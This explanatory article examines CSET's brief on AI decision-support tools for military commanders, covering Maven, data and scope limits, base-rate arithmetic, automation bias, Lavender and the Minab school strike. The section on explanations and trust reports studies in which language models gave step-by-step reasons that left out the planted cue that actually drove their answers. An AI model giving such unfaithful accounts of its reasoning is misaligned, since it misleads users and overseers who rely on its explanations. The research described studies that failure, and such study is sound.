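# CSET's safeguards for AI in military decision-making

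## The 2025 report and the military systems it covers

*AI for Military Decision-Making* is a policy brief by Probasco, Toner and colleagues about software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help military commanders make decisions in war. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in April 2025. It gives commanders three questions to ask about such software and five measures to take when they deploy it.

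Emelia Probasco, the lead author, is a senior fellow at CSET and had published a study of the US military's Maven Smart System the year before. Helen Toner was the centre's director of strategy and foundational research grants, and Matthew Burtell was a junior fellow on the grants team. Tim G. J. Rudner, a machine learning researcher, held a faculty fellowship at New York University. The four wrote for leaders who have to decide whether to use an AI system but are not AI specialists. They wanted a simpler starting point than the US Department of Defense's long guidance on the responsible use of AI or other researchers' detailed legal work.

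The 2025 report draws on public statements by governments and armed forces, company advertisements and demonstration videos, and existing research on machine learning and human error. The researchers ran no experiments and tested no software. An appendix samples the systems they surveyed in fourteen entries, most of them American, each with a quotation that usually comes from the maker or sponsor. The researchers state that they "do not have exact information about the inner workings" of these products, and that a commander may be no better placed. The survey is therefore good evidence of what armed forces ask for and what companies promise, but weak evidence of what any one product does. The report's warnings rest on general research, so they apply to a particular product only as far as it resembles the systems studied in that research.

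### Decision support and the operational level of war

An AI-enabled decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to inform human decisions. It may fuse data from many sensors into one map, propose targets or draft plans. Probasco and colleagues distinguish decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in the last part of its flight or steering a drone swarm.

Computerised decision aids predate the current interest in AI by decades. Older aids follow rules that programmers wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. One example is a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An AI-DSS draws statistical patterns from large sets of data, and its users often cannot trace how it got from input to output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain this difference in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the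 University of Southern Denmark. They also object to the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, when in many instances, they argue, it appears to weaken the human role. They too worked without privileged access, which they say makes it hard to establish exactly what such a system did in a given use of force.

Military planners sort decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, a unit fights a single engagement. At the strategic level, national leaders consider campaigns and major operations as a whole. At the operational level, between the two, a commander coordinates several units, arranges their supplies and generates targets for the artillery. Probasco and colleagues concentrate on the operational level, though they concede that the boundaries are not always clear. They exclude tools for procurement and investment decisions, peacetime monitoring, and tactical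 targeting, such as an advanced sight for an assault rifle.

The authors sort the tasks that officials and companies have proposed for AI into three groups:

- **Situational awareness.** Examples are mapping friendly and enemy forces, and spotting anomalies in ship movements or financial transactions.
- **Planning and execution.** A system might match artillery targets with weapons, or generate courses of action, meaning candidate plans for the commander to choose from.
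- **Prediction.** This group includes forecasting whether a course of action will succeed, and forecasting political instability or popular uprisings.

Some systems in the list don't fit the operational level. Forecasts of instability mostly serve national governments, and the contractor Leidos promises global forecasts up to five years ahead from one product in the appendix. The report acknowledges that its list mixes levels. Companies including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI promote products that belong to more than one group, so that a tool for mapping the battlefield also supports planning or predicts outcomes. Other systems have a single purpose, such as a research programme of the US intelligence agencies that aims only to challenge analysts' conclusions so that they argue better from their evidence.

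### Why commanders want these tools

A commander at the operational level has to know where friendly units are, what condition they are in and how they will get supplies, while gathering intelligence on an enemy who hides and trying to avoid harming civilians. Soldiers call the resulting confusion the fog of war. Sensors have multiplied, and Probasco and colleagues describe the information now reaching headquarters as both overwhelming and imperfect. Software that can sort this information quickly is therefore appealing.

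The report introduces its caution with a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. In the sixth century BCE, Croesus, the king of Lydia, asked the oracles whether to make war on the Persians, and was told that if he did he would destroy a great empire. He went to war and destroyed his own. The report compares Croesus to a person consulting an AI system, who also faces a decision of the highest stakes with poor information and badly wants a clear answer. It stresses that oracles and AI systems are themselves very different. The prophecy was also accurate, and the disaster came from Croesus's misreading of it.

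A closer precedent comes from operations research, the use of mathematics to study military and industrial decisions. Some of its models deal with a narrow physical problem, such as how a dogfight will end, which weapon suits which target, or how a munition breaks into fragments. Campaign models such as TACWAR, THUNDER and STORM combine several models and sources of data to estimate how a whole campaign will go, and some of their inputs are statistical inferences from past wars or plain assumptions. Validating a model means checking its output against what actually happens. Armed forces have used tactical and operational models even though few of them, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, according to a 2022 systematic review cited by Probasco and colleagues.

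According to the report, users find that even an unvalidated model can help structure a decision and challenge a commander's assumptions, but relying on it too heavily is dangerous. The report describes the same temptation with AI, which has revived the old hope of a machine that can interpret the battlefield and predict what comes next. Among the government statements it collects, a Russian text looks forward to "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" from political and military decisions. A 2020 Australian defence paper is much more cautious and describes high-level strategic decisions as beyond the AI of its day.

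### Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining battlefield data and managing targeting. It grew out of a team that Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations, under Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the project moved from intelligence analysis to artillery. The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to it. Cukor wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations, and he found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army keeps ready to deploy quickly anywhere in the world.

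The corps developed its version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began in 2020 as practice in directing artillery and other long-range weapons, after the corps was ordered to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", according to one of its generals at a conference covered by MeriTalk. Soldiers and software developers rehearsed the whole sequence together, from looking for possible targets to identifying and locating them, narrowing the list to those they could lawfully attack, ranking these and assigning them to firing units. Each round started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles and soon learned in the next exercise whether the changes worked. At least 21 companies took part, and Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and the workflow software.

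Maven draws on commercial and military satellites and other sensors. Computer vision algorithms, which recognise objects in images, flag pictures for an analyst to review. A request to strike then passes up the chain of command on screen, and after the strike the system stores the damage assessment. Without Maven, according to Probasco, staff do this work by hand, with many delays and chances for error.

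She reports that the corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

Probasco explains how the military built Maven and deliberately leaves out the details of how it is used. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Most of the people interviewed had a stake in the project's success. Her comparison with Iraq covers efficiency and staffing but includes no error rate. Some of her evidence does concern quality. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed,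 and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. The corps knew its tool well and had the developers close at hand, advantages that a unit receiving the finished product can't count on.

That matters more now than when the brief came out. In 2025 Probasco and colleagues could cite the corps's use of Maven for artillery as an example of a narrowly scoped system. By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The growth came with the war against Iran. A second official said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets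 in 38 days of that war. In March the deputy secretary of defense had ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The version that the 18th Airborne Corps built had no settled place in the budget in 2024.

### Three questions and five recommendations

The brief's advice has two parts. The first is a framework for judging a system, which CSET sums up in three questions. Is the scope of the system well defined and understood? Does the training data support its conclusions? What can the human and the machine do, and fail to do, when they work as a team? CSET discusses ten problems under these headings: four about scope, three about data and three about people working with machines.

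The second part lists five recommendations for those who deploy a system: set criteria for when and where to use it, train and qualify the operators, certify units regularly, appoint a Responsible AI officer, and document incidents and harms. Probasco and colleagues point out that all five deal with "organizations and people, not with the technologies themselves". They think technical improvement is important, but they assume that AI systems will still have shortcomings that only human governance can contain.

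The three questions and the recommendations both cover operators and their training, but they serve different purposes. A commander who asks the questions may conclude that a system is wrong for the job. The recommendations are for running a system that someone has decided to use, and certification cannot supply data that the developers never had. The report does not pair each recommendation with a question or say how good an answer has to be before a commander should go ahead, so the commander must judge that.

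Most of this was already in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a conference paper that the same four authors, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, presented in October 2024. It has the same three questions and nearly the same five recommendations. The 2025 brief focuses more closely on operational decisions. It adds a definition of the operational level, a list of excluded tools, and a warning about using a tool built for one level of war at another. The 2024 paper does not mention Maven. It discusses Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in the main text, while the 2025 brief moves Lavender to the appendix.

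The recommended officer's title also changed, from "AI safety officer" in 2024 to "Responsible AI officer". The 2024 title was chosen by analogy with the weapons safety and occupational safety officers that many units already have. The new title keeps the analogy and matches the Department of Defense's vocabulary, since the department publishes its guidance as the Responsible AI Toolkit.

The 2025 report leaves out a useful passage from the conference paper, in which Probasco and colleagues compared two ways of displaying the same finding. A system could show a 90 percent chance of an uprising, or it could show that in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators, unrest followed within a certain number of weeks. They preferred the second because it gives the user an observation to weigh rather than a verdict. Few other passages in either version give advice on how to word a system's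 output.

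## Scope and data: what a system can reliably tell a commander

Careful wording helps only when a finding is backed by good evidence. Probasco and colleagues' first two questions for commanders, about scope and data, concern that evidence. Figures from Maven itself are available for one problem of scope, a change of setting.

### Changes of setting

Most current AI systems use deep learning, in which training adjusts a model until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. The model learns any patterns that help predict the right label, including some that hold only where the examples came from. Those patterns may no longer hold after a context shift, or distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. For example, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the COVID-19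 pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues also warn against tracking social movements across the Middle East with software tuned to a single dialect of Arabic.

CSET's main illustration is a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. The brief shows pictures of Houston, Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany side by side. A model trained on Houston might have learned to link flooding with the colour of the water there, or with the way it lies around a certain kind of street. The other two landscapes look very different, so CSET concludes that the model would not necessarily perform well on them. The brief reports no test, so the example explains why accuracy might fall but not by how much.

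Project Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse drone video. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. According to Pentagon figures reported in the press in early 2024, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad conditions such as snow.

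*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

These figures don't form a trend, since they may cover different objects, sensors and definitions of success. The comparison of Afghanistan with the Philippines comes closest to measuring context shift. The 2024 figures may well be out of date because developers keep changing the models, but officials have been slow to release newer figures. At the September 2026 conference that Harper covered, they gave the numbers of users and of targets struck, but no accuracy rate. The older figures also lack a false-alarm rate, so software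 that finds 60 percent of tanks might mistake very few other objects for tanks, or a great many.

Developers can retrain a model for a new region, but a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Until they have retrained it, someone has to notice the decline in performance, as soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps did. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that tools to detect such failures automatically mostly don't exist yet. Many image classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, but they can be wrong with high confidence, so an operator can't rely on the score to reveal that the model is working in conditions it can't handle. Probasco and colleagues recommend testing a system under different operational conditions and telling users where it performs well and badly.

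### Predicting objects and predicting people

Recognising an object is only part of what a commander needs. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, retells a case revealed in Manson's book. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

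The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the image could not show what the men in it intended. Shabibi found no evidence that early Maven reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm rose after its introduction. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the software.

Probasco and colleagues ask for additional scrutiny of any system that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. The impact point of a ballistic missile can be predicted on this basis, using data on its flight and physical laws that engineers understand well. Weather also obeys physical laws, and people have observed it for centuries with ever better instruments, yet forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead. Human decisions are more complex, less well understood and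 only partly observable.

Many useful military predictions are harder to make than predicting a missile's path but easier than predicting an uprising. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the Army forecasts the ammunition its artillery will need, using the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation. Maven already holds the planned targets, so calculating the shells needed for them is close to arithmetic. The number of new targets the enemy will present next week is much harder to estimate. A commander could rely on the calculation for planned fires and treat the rest of the forecast as a guess, which would be more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole forecast.

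### Systems without clear limits

Some tools have a very narrow scope. One that Probasco and colleagues mention uses an image to find a sniper's blind spots, and another reviews documents before their release to allies. Products built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that answers in ordinary language, are at the opposite extreme. Early demonstrations presented them as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that a single soldier could ask to identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands straight to a remotely piloted vehicle. Under the paper's definition, sending those commands is physical control, not decision support.

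Each of these jobs needs a different test. Testers can check an identification against a known vehicle and a fact against a reference work, but they have no correct answer to check a course of action against. Success at one job is weak evidence of success at another, yet the chat window accepts any request and returns a fluent reply. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to unknowingly use such a system for tasks on which nobody has validated it. LLMs can also generate plausible but made-up reasons for their answers, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

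Scope also depends on the user. A trained intelligence officer might safely use an LLM to summarise reports, because the officer knows enough to notice a missed indicator or an invented detail. A senior commander may lack that background. Similarly, a model for long-term investment decisions can rest on assumptions that its expert users understand but hurried headquarters staff do not. CSET does not object in principle to LLMs in decision support, but it wants clear guidelines on their use and guardrails in the software itself.

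### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Irreducible uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that more data cannot remove. Probasco and colleagues explain it with a fair coin. Someone who doesn't know the coin is fair can estimate its chance of heads by flipping it many times. The estimate's typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true chance of heads and n is the number of flips. With p at 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000, at which point the estimate will nearly always fall between 49 and 51 percent. But even after 10,000 flips, the next one is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

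CSET compares predicting an enemy commander's actions with predicting an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. Unlike a coin, which has fixed odds, an enemy who notices that others can predict his moves will change them, so his past record may be a poor guide. But evidence can remove some of the uncertainty about an enemy, which it can't do for a fair coin toss. An intercepted order or a column of fuel trucks, for example, may well reveal where an army is going. Nobody knows beforehand how much of the uncertainty can be removed.

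Probasco and colleagues accept that an AI-DSS may reduce the number of unknowns, but they object to the belief that it could eliminate uncertainty, a hope they find in the Russian text on AI. Real operations also lack the fixed rules of a game like rock-paper-scissors. Probasco and colleagues ask what happens if the rock is the size of a pebble and the scissors are large and made of titanium. Even when the odds are good, a commander has to prepare for the less likely move.

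### Poor, skewed and scarce data

Weather forecasters have a huge number of accurate measurements of the same atmosphere they are forecasting. Data about people is worse for forecasting because researchers can observe opinions and plans only through what people say and do, and data from one group may not hold for another.

Developers who lack real examples sometimes generate simulated ones. This works well for missiles. Engineers write equations for thrust, drag and gravity, and correct the simulation by comparing its results with test launches. They can then run thousands of virtual launches cheaply and train a model on them. To simulate an uprising, a developer would have to assume how grievances turn into protest and how protest spreads, and couldn't stage an uprising to test those assumptions. A model trained on the results would learn the assumptions, and more simulated cases wouldn't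 provide any evidence that they are correct.

Data is skewed when it represents some things better than others, which happens even with data on a commander's own forces. Units with poor communications may send wrong positions or none, while one sensor can send a large amount of data about a small area. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. The resulting gaps in the data are unlikely to be random, because the units under the heaviest attack may be the ones that lose contact. The Army's routine reports on fuel, ammunition and maintenance also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

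Information about an enemy is less reliable, since some adversaries hide better than others and some plant false signals. Social media data is distorted because each platform attracts a different public, and people's posts may not match their behaviour or even their opinions. Collecting more data from a skewed source doesn't correct the skew. Data can also go out of date, like the record behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

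Relevant data can also be scarce. A developer can gather millions of posts and news reports to help predict uprisings, but the uprisings themselves number in the hundreds at most. Adversaries also carefully conceal their rarest and most valuable weapons. With so few observations, Probasco and colleagues consider traditional intelligence analysis more valuable than AI, because an analyst can draw on a rich understanding of the particular case.

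### How often an alarm is right

An invented example shows how rare events affect a warning system. Suppose that analysts watch a number of regions for a total of 1,000 region-months, and that uprisings occur in 10 of these. A detector raises the alarm in 90 percent of the months with an uprising. It also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other months. The expected results are:

| | Uprising | No uprising | Total |
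|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| No alarm | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms are correct, or about 15 percent. Quiet months outnumber uprisings by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. For 90 percent of alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. The detector still has some value, because the chance of an uprising is 15 percent after an alarm, compared with 1 percent in any given month. That might justify a closer look by analysts but would hardly justify moving troops. A seller could truthfully call the detector 95 percent accurate, because it gives the right answer in 949.5 of the 1,000 months, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate.

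The same numbers can be used to test Probasco and colleagues' 2024 preference for reporting past cases over giving a probability. The researchers counted a statement about past cases as awareness, not prediction, and argued that the difference between a well-defined system and a riskier predictive one often depends on such wording.

The detector in the example catches 90 percent of uprisings, but an uprising follows 15 percent of its alarms. The commander's screen should show the 15 percent figure, and neither "a 90% chance of an uprising" nor "in 90% of cases" would be justified. Wording based on past cases makes the right figure easier to find, because it leads the designer to count what happened after earlier alarms, but it doesn't stop the designer from inserting the wrong one.

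The Brier score measures the size of that mistake as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an uprising counts as 1 and a quiet month as 0. Lower scores are better. An analyst who ignores the detector and forecasts a 1 percent chance every month scores 0.0099. One who reads each alarm as a 15 percent chance, and the absence of an alarm as a 0.1 percent chance, scores slightly better, at 0.0086. Reading each alarm as a 90 percent chance gives a score of 0.041, about four times the score without a detector.

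A percentage of past cases also hides how many cases there were. If the indicators had appeared together ten times and unrest had followed nine times, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. "Nine of ten past cases" would give a commander more information than "90 percent". Either statement is in effect a forecast, because anyone who reads that unrest usually follows these indicators, and sees them now, will expect unrest. It therefore needs the scrutiny that CSET recommends for predictions, whatever the designer calls it.

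### Maven's growth and the case for broad tools

Keeping a tool's scope narrow would avoid many of these problems, but the US military has expanded Maven. A five-year contract in May 2024 provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a specialized field (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025 and more than five times as many by September 2026. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

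It has also taken on more functions as it has replaced older systems. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness, budgeting, and modelling and simulation among the uses officials have found for it.

CSET's own later work gives good reasons for a broad scope. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine the 72-hour cycle in which staff plan air strikes. Planners keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters end up with different versions, which can result in harm to civilians or attacks on friendly forces. In one example, a target requires four missiles of a type that pilots need a specific qualification to use. A squadron has two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the software can't tell whether they could fly the mission unless it also has data on the pilots'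 qualifications.

Delivery companies already run comparable scheduling software, so CSET concludes that the main obstacle is access to data held by individual units. It estimates that the systems it proposes, which do not exist yet, might match aircraft to missions in a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, extends the argument to allies. Probasco and two other researchers examine a shared map of the battlefield, joint targeting decisions, the release of information to partners, and translation. They find that the remaining obstacles are mainly political and bureaucratic. NATO's version of Maven received its first security accreditation in six months, while accreditation on US networks can take up to 18 months. This accreditation covers the security of the network and its data, so it doesn't show that a translation is accurate or a target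 correct.

General-purpose models strengthen the case for a broad scope, at least on speed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven draws on more than 179 data feeds, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included LLMs and 5,000 with them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank paper that calls these tools a neglected source of military risk, accepts that the most advanced general models can process information faster and at greater scale than human analysts.

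These models also weaken the 2025 brief's argument about scarce data, which applies best to a detector trained only on past uprisings. An LLM has learned from a vast range of text about history and politics, and might supply some of the context that, according to the brief, makes human analysts valuable. This makes useful political forecasts more plausible, but speed at processing targets is not evidence of forecasting skill. To show that skill, a developer would have to record forecasts in advance, score them against events and beat simple rules such as predicting a 1 percent chance every month.

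Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still advise limiting scope. They call for "scoped AI applications" and reject a massive LLM agent that "does it all". In their design, the platform is broad, but each AI component has a limited job, such as drawing up a delivery schedule or preparing a version of a document that allies may read. On this view, Maven's growth is compatible with the 2025 brief, provided that someone validates each use separately. Good performance at finding tanks in a desert doesn't show that a system can find them in a jungle, let alone handle budgets. Even an unchanged function may need a new test when its new users have different training.

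Merging systems makes data errors harder to notice. When two systems with different data produce conflicting results, staff have a reason to check again. If every function relies on the same database, one wrong entry can affect the map, the target list and the supply plan together, so comparing the three won't reveal the error. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions themselves, could add to the problem by building each step on an earlier mistake. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations.

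Validating each use separately also takes a lot of work. For example, five functions, six regions and two groups of users would make 60 combinations to test, and the 2025 brief recommends that units keep testing after deployment. A commander with few testers would have to start with the functions whose errors can kill people, such as proposing targets, and test budgeting later.

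## How operators and organisations misuse good and bad advice

Even a well-tested system can contribute to a bad decision, because an operator may accept a wrong answer or dismiss a correct warning. Probasco and colleagues therefore ask commanders to judge the operator and the machine as a single system, in the setting where they will work together. Commanders can't judge Maven this way from its published accuracy figures, which cover the software and human analysts separately but not analysts using the software.

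Suppose a system labels 1,000 buildings as military or civilian and gets 840 right. An operator who accepts every label also gets 840 right. A more careful operator, who accepts 95 percent of the correct labels and catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, gets 894 right. Now suppose the designers add a persuasive explanation to each label, and the operator accepts 98 percent of the correct labels but catches only 40 percent of the wrong ones. The total barely changes, at about 887, but the number of wrong labels accepted rises from 64 to 96. Some of those will be civilian buildings labelled as military, and the team's overall accuracy would not show the increase.

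### Explanations and trust

Probasco and colleagues warn that when LLMs make up reasons for their answers, those reasons tend to fit what the user expects, and that such explanations make people more likely to accept bad recommendations. They cite one study for each claim.

The first is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and told the models to reason step by step. Some prompts contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a user's remark suggesting that a particular option was right, or a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues then read 426 explanations that supported the cued answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

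The user's remark fits CSET's point about expectations well, but the worked examples don't, because they contained a pattern that users need not have had in mind. The more general finding is that an explanation can leave out what determined the answer. If an intelligence officer asked whether a building was still a naval barracks and added that it probably was, the model's agreement would be poor confirmation, however good its reasons sounded.

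Both models are now obsolete. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer ones in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints in questions and measured how often a model that used a hint acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These rates are much higher than one in 426, but the cues and scoring differed, so the figures don't measure progress. Stronger models have since replaced these two as well.

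CSET's second source is *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021). Crowd workers judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions. Some workers saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The AI's help improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

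The study by Bansal and colleagues supports only part of CSET's claim. According to the brief, research has shown that "such unfaithful explanations" increase the acceptance of errors. But some of the explanations in the study highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's answer, and human experts wrote the others; none were fabricated by an LLM. In one way the result is more worrying than CSET's version, because it suggests that making explanations honest would not be enough.

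*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that comes closer to testing the claim. In it, 308 people answered factual questions with help from LLM responses. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The experiment did not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, and its participants were not military staff working under fire. But the results give designers a reason to show an operator the underlying report or image, with its date, instead of a longer explanation.

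### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it, also affects people who use software much simpler than AI. The brief lists other biases that software can strengthen or weaken, including confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks) and ambiguity aversion (preferring known risks to unknown ones). Probasco and colleagues suggest that AI might help people under stress avoid such errors.

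To explain automation bias, CSET compares two air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The comparison comes from *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a November 2024 CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. Both systems track aircraft and missiles and can fire interceptors with little human input. The Army ran Patriot in a largely automatic mode and trained its crews to trust it. The Navy gave ships' commanders more control over what Aegis could do by itself, and trained crews to set and adjust those limits.

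In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Both times, the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, and attribute much of the difference between their records to how each service trained and organised its people. A comparison of two systems can't prove this, since ships and land batteries also face different threats and have different crews and sensors. But it makes it hard to treat automation bias purely as a weakness of individual operators.

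In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. They were in a gunfight with Iranian boats and expected an attack. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the system had the right information and frightened people misread it. Training that only taught crews to distrust their screens would not have helped. The disaster led the Navy to set up its research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which Probasco and colleagues cite.

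### Speed and smaller staffs

The third concern is that software that speeds up decisions and reduces the staff needed for a task puts pressure on commanders to "do more with less", as Probasco and colleagues put it. Leaders may cut headquarters staff before they know which jobs the software can take over. They may also expect more decisions without checking whether people can still make them properly.

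If all 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell did nothing but review targets, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each. That may be enough to dismiss a burnt-out tank, but it is very little time to find out whether a building has changed hands since someone last photographed it.

In their 2024 conference paper, Probasco and colleagues illustrated the danger with Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. They cited reports that staff had used the systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, and that policy then changed. Their source, an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, quoted one person as saying, "We put everything into automated systems." Abraham reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Officers described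 spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that about 10 percent of the markings were wrong.

The appendix of the 2025 brief quotes the Israeli military, which describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and Gospel as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to research further.

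The two accounts conflict mostly over how people used the software. A database that cross-references intelligence can become a target list if officers stop checking its entries, so the military's description of the tool does not rebut the allegation about how officers checked them. The officers were anonymous, the military was defending itself, and neither side has released records showing how long reviews took. CSET lost its best illustration of an organisation changing its policy while keeping the same tool when it moved Lavender to the appendix.

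The brief is also inconsistent about extreme situations. Its summary warns that overreliance can lead to poor decisions "especially in extreme situations when risk tolerance is high", but its body says that some of these systems may be right for "only the most extreme situations". The body's wording also appears in the 2024 paper, so the summary may be a garbled version of it.

Both statements can be true, though. The example in the body of the paper is the Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews may switch on that mode only under strict conditions. When a missile is seconds away, the ship could be lost if the crew delays, so the risk of a mistake is worth taking. The same urgency makes it unlikely that anyone will question the machine. A commander would need to ask whether the enemy is forcing the pace or headquarters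 has chosen it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

That distinction matters for the deadliest known targeting error of the war with Iran. US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026) said American and Israeli air strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026. The provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was hit an hour later. The school stood in or beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

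The death toll differs by source. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Accounts based on Bloomberg's reporting put the number of children killed at about 120.

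There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the attack. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images, photographs and video indicating that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the group of buildings. Cohen's sources said that the US military's early damage assessments, completed within a week, indicated that the US was responsible. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks and that the images of missile fragments might be AI-generated, but offered no evidence for either. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

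Most accounts trace the error to an outdated US target record that described the building as part of a military base. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

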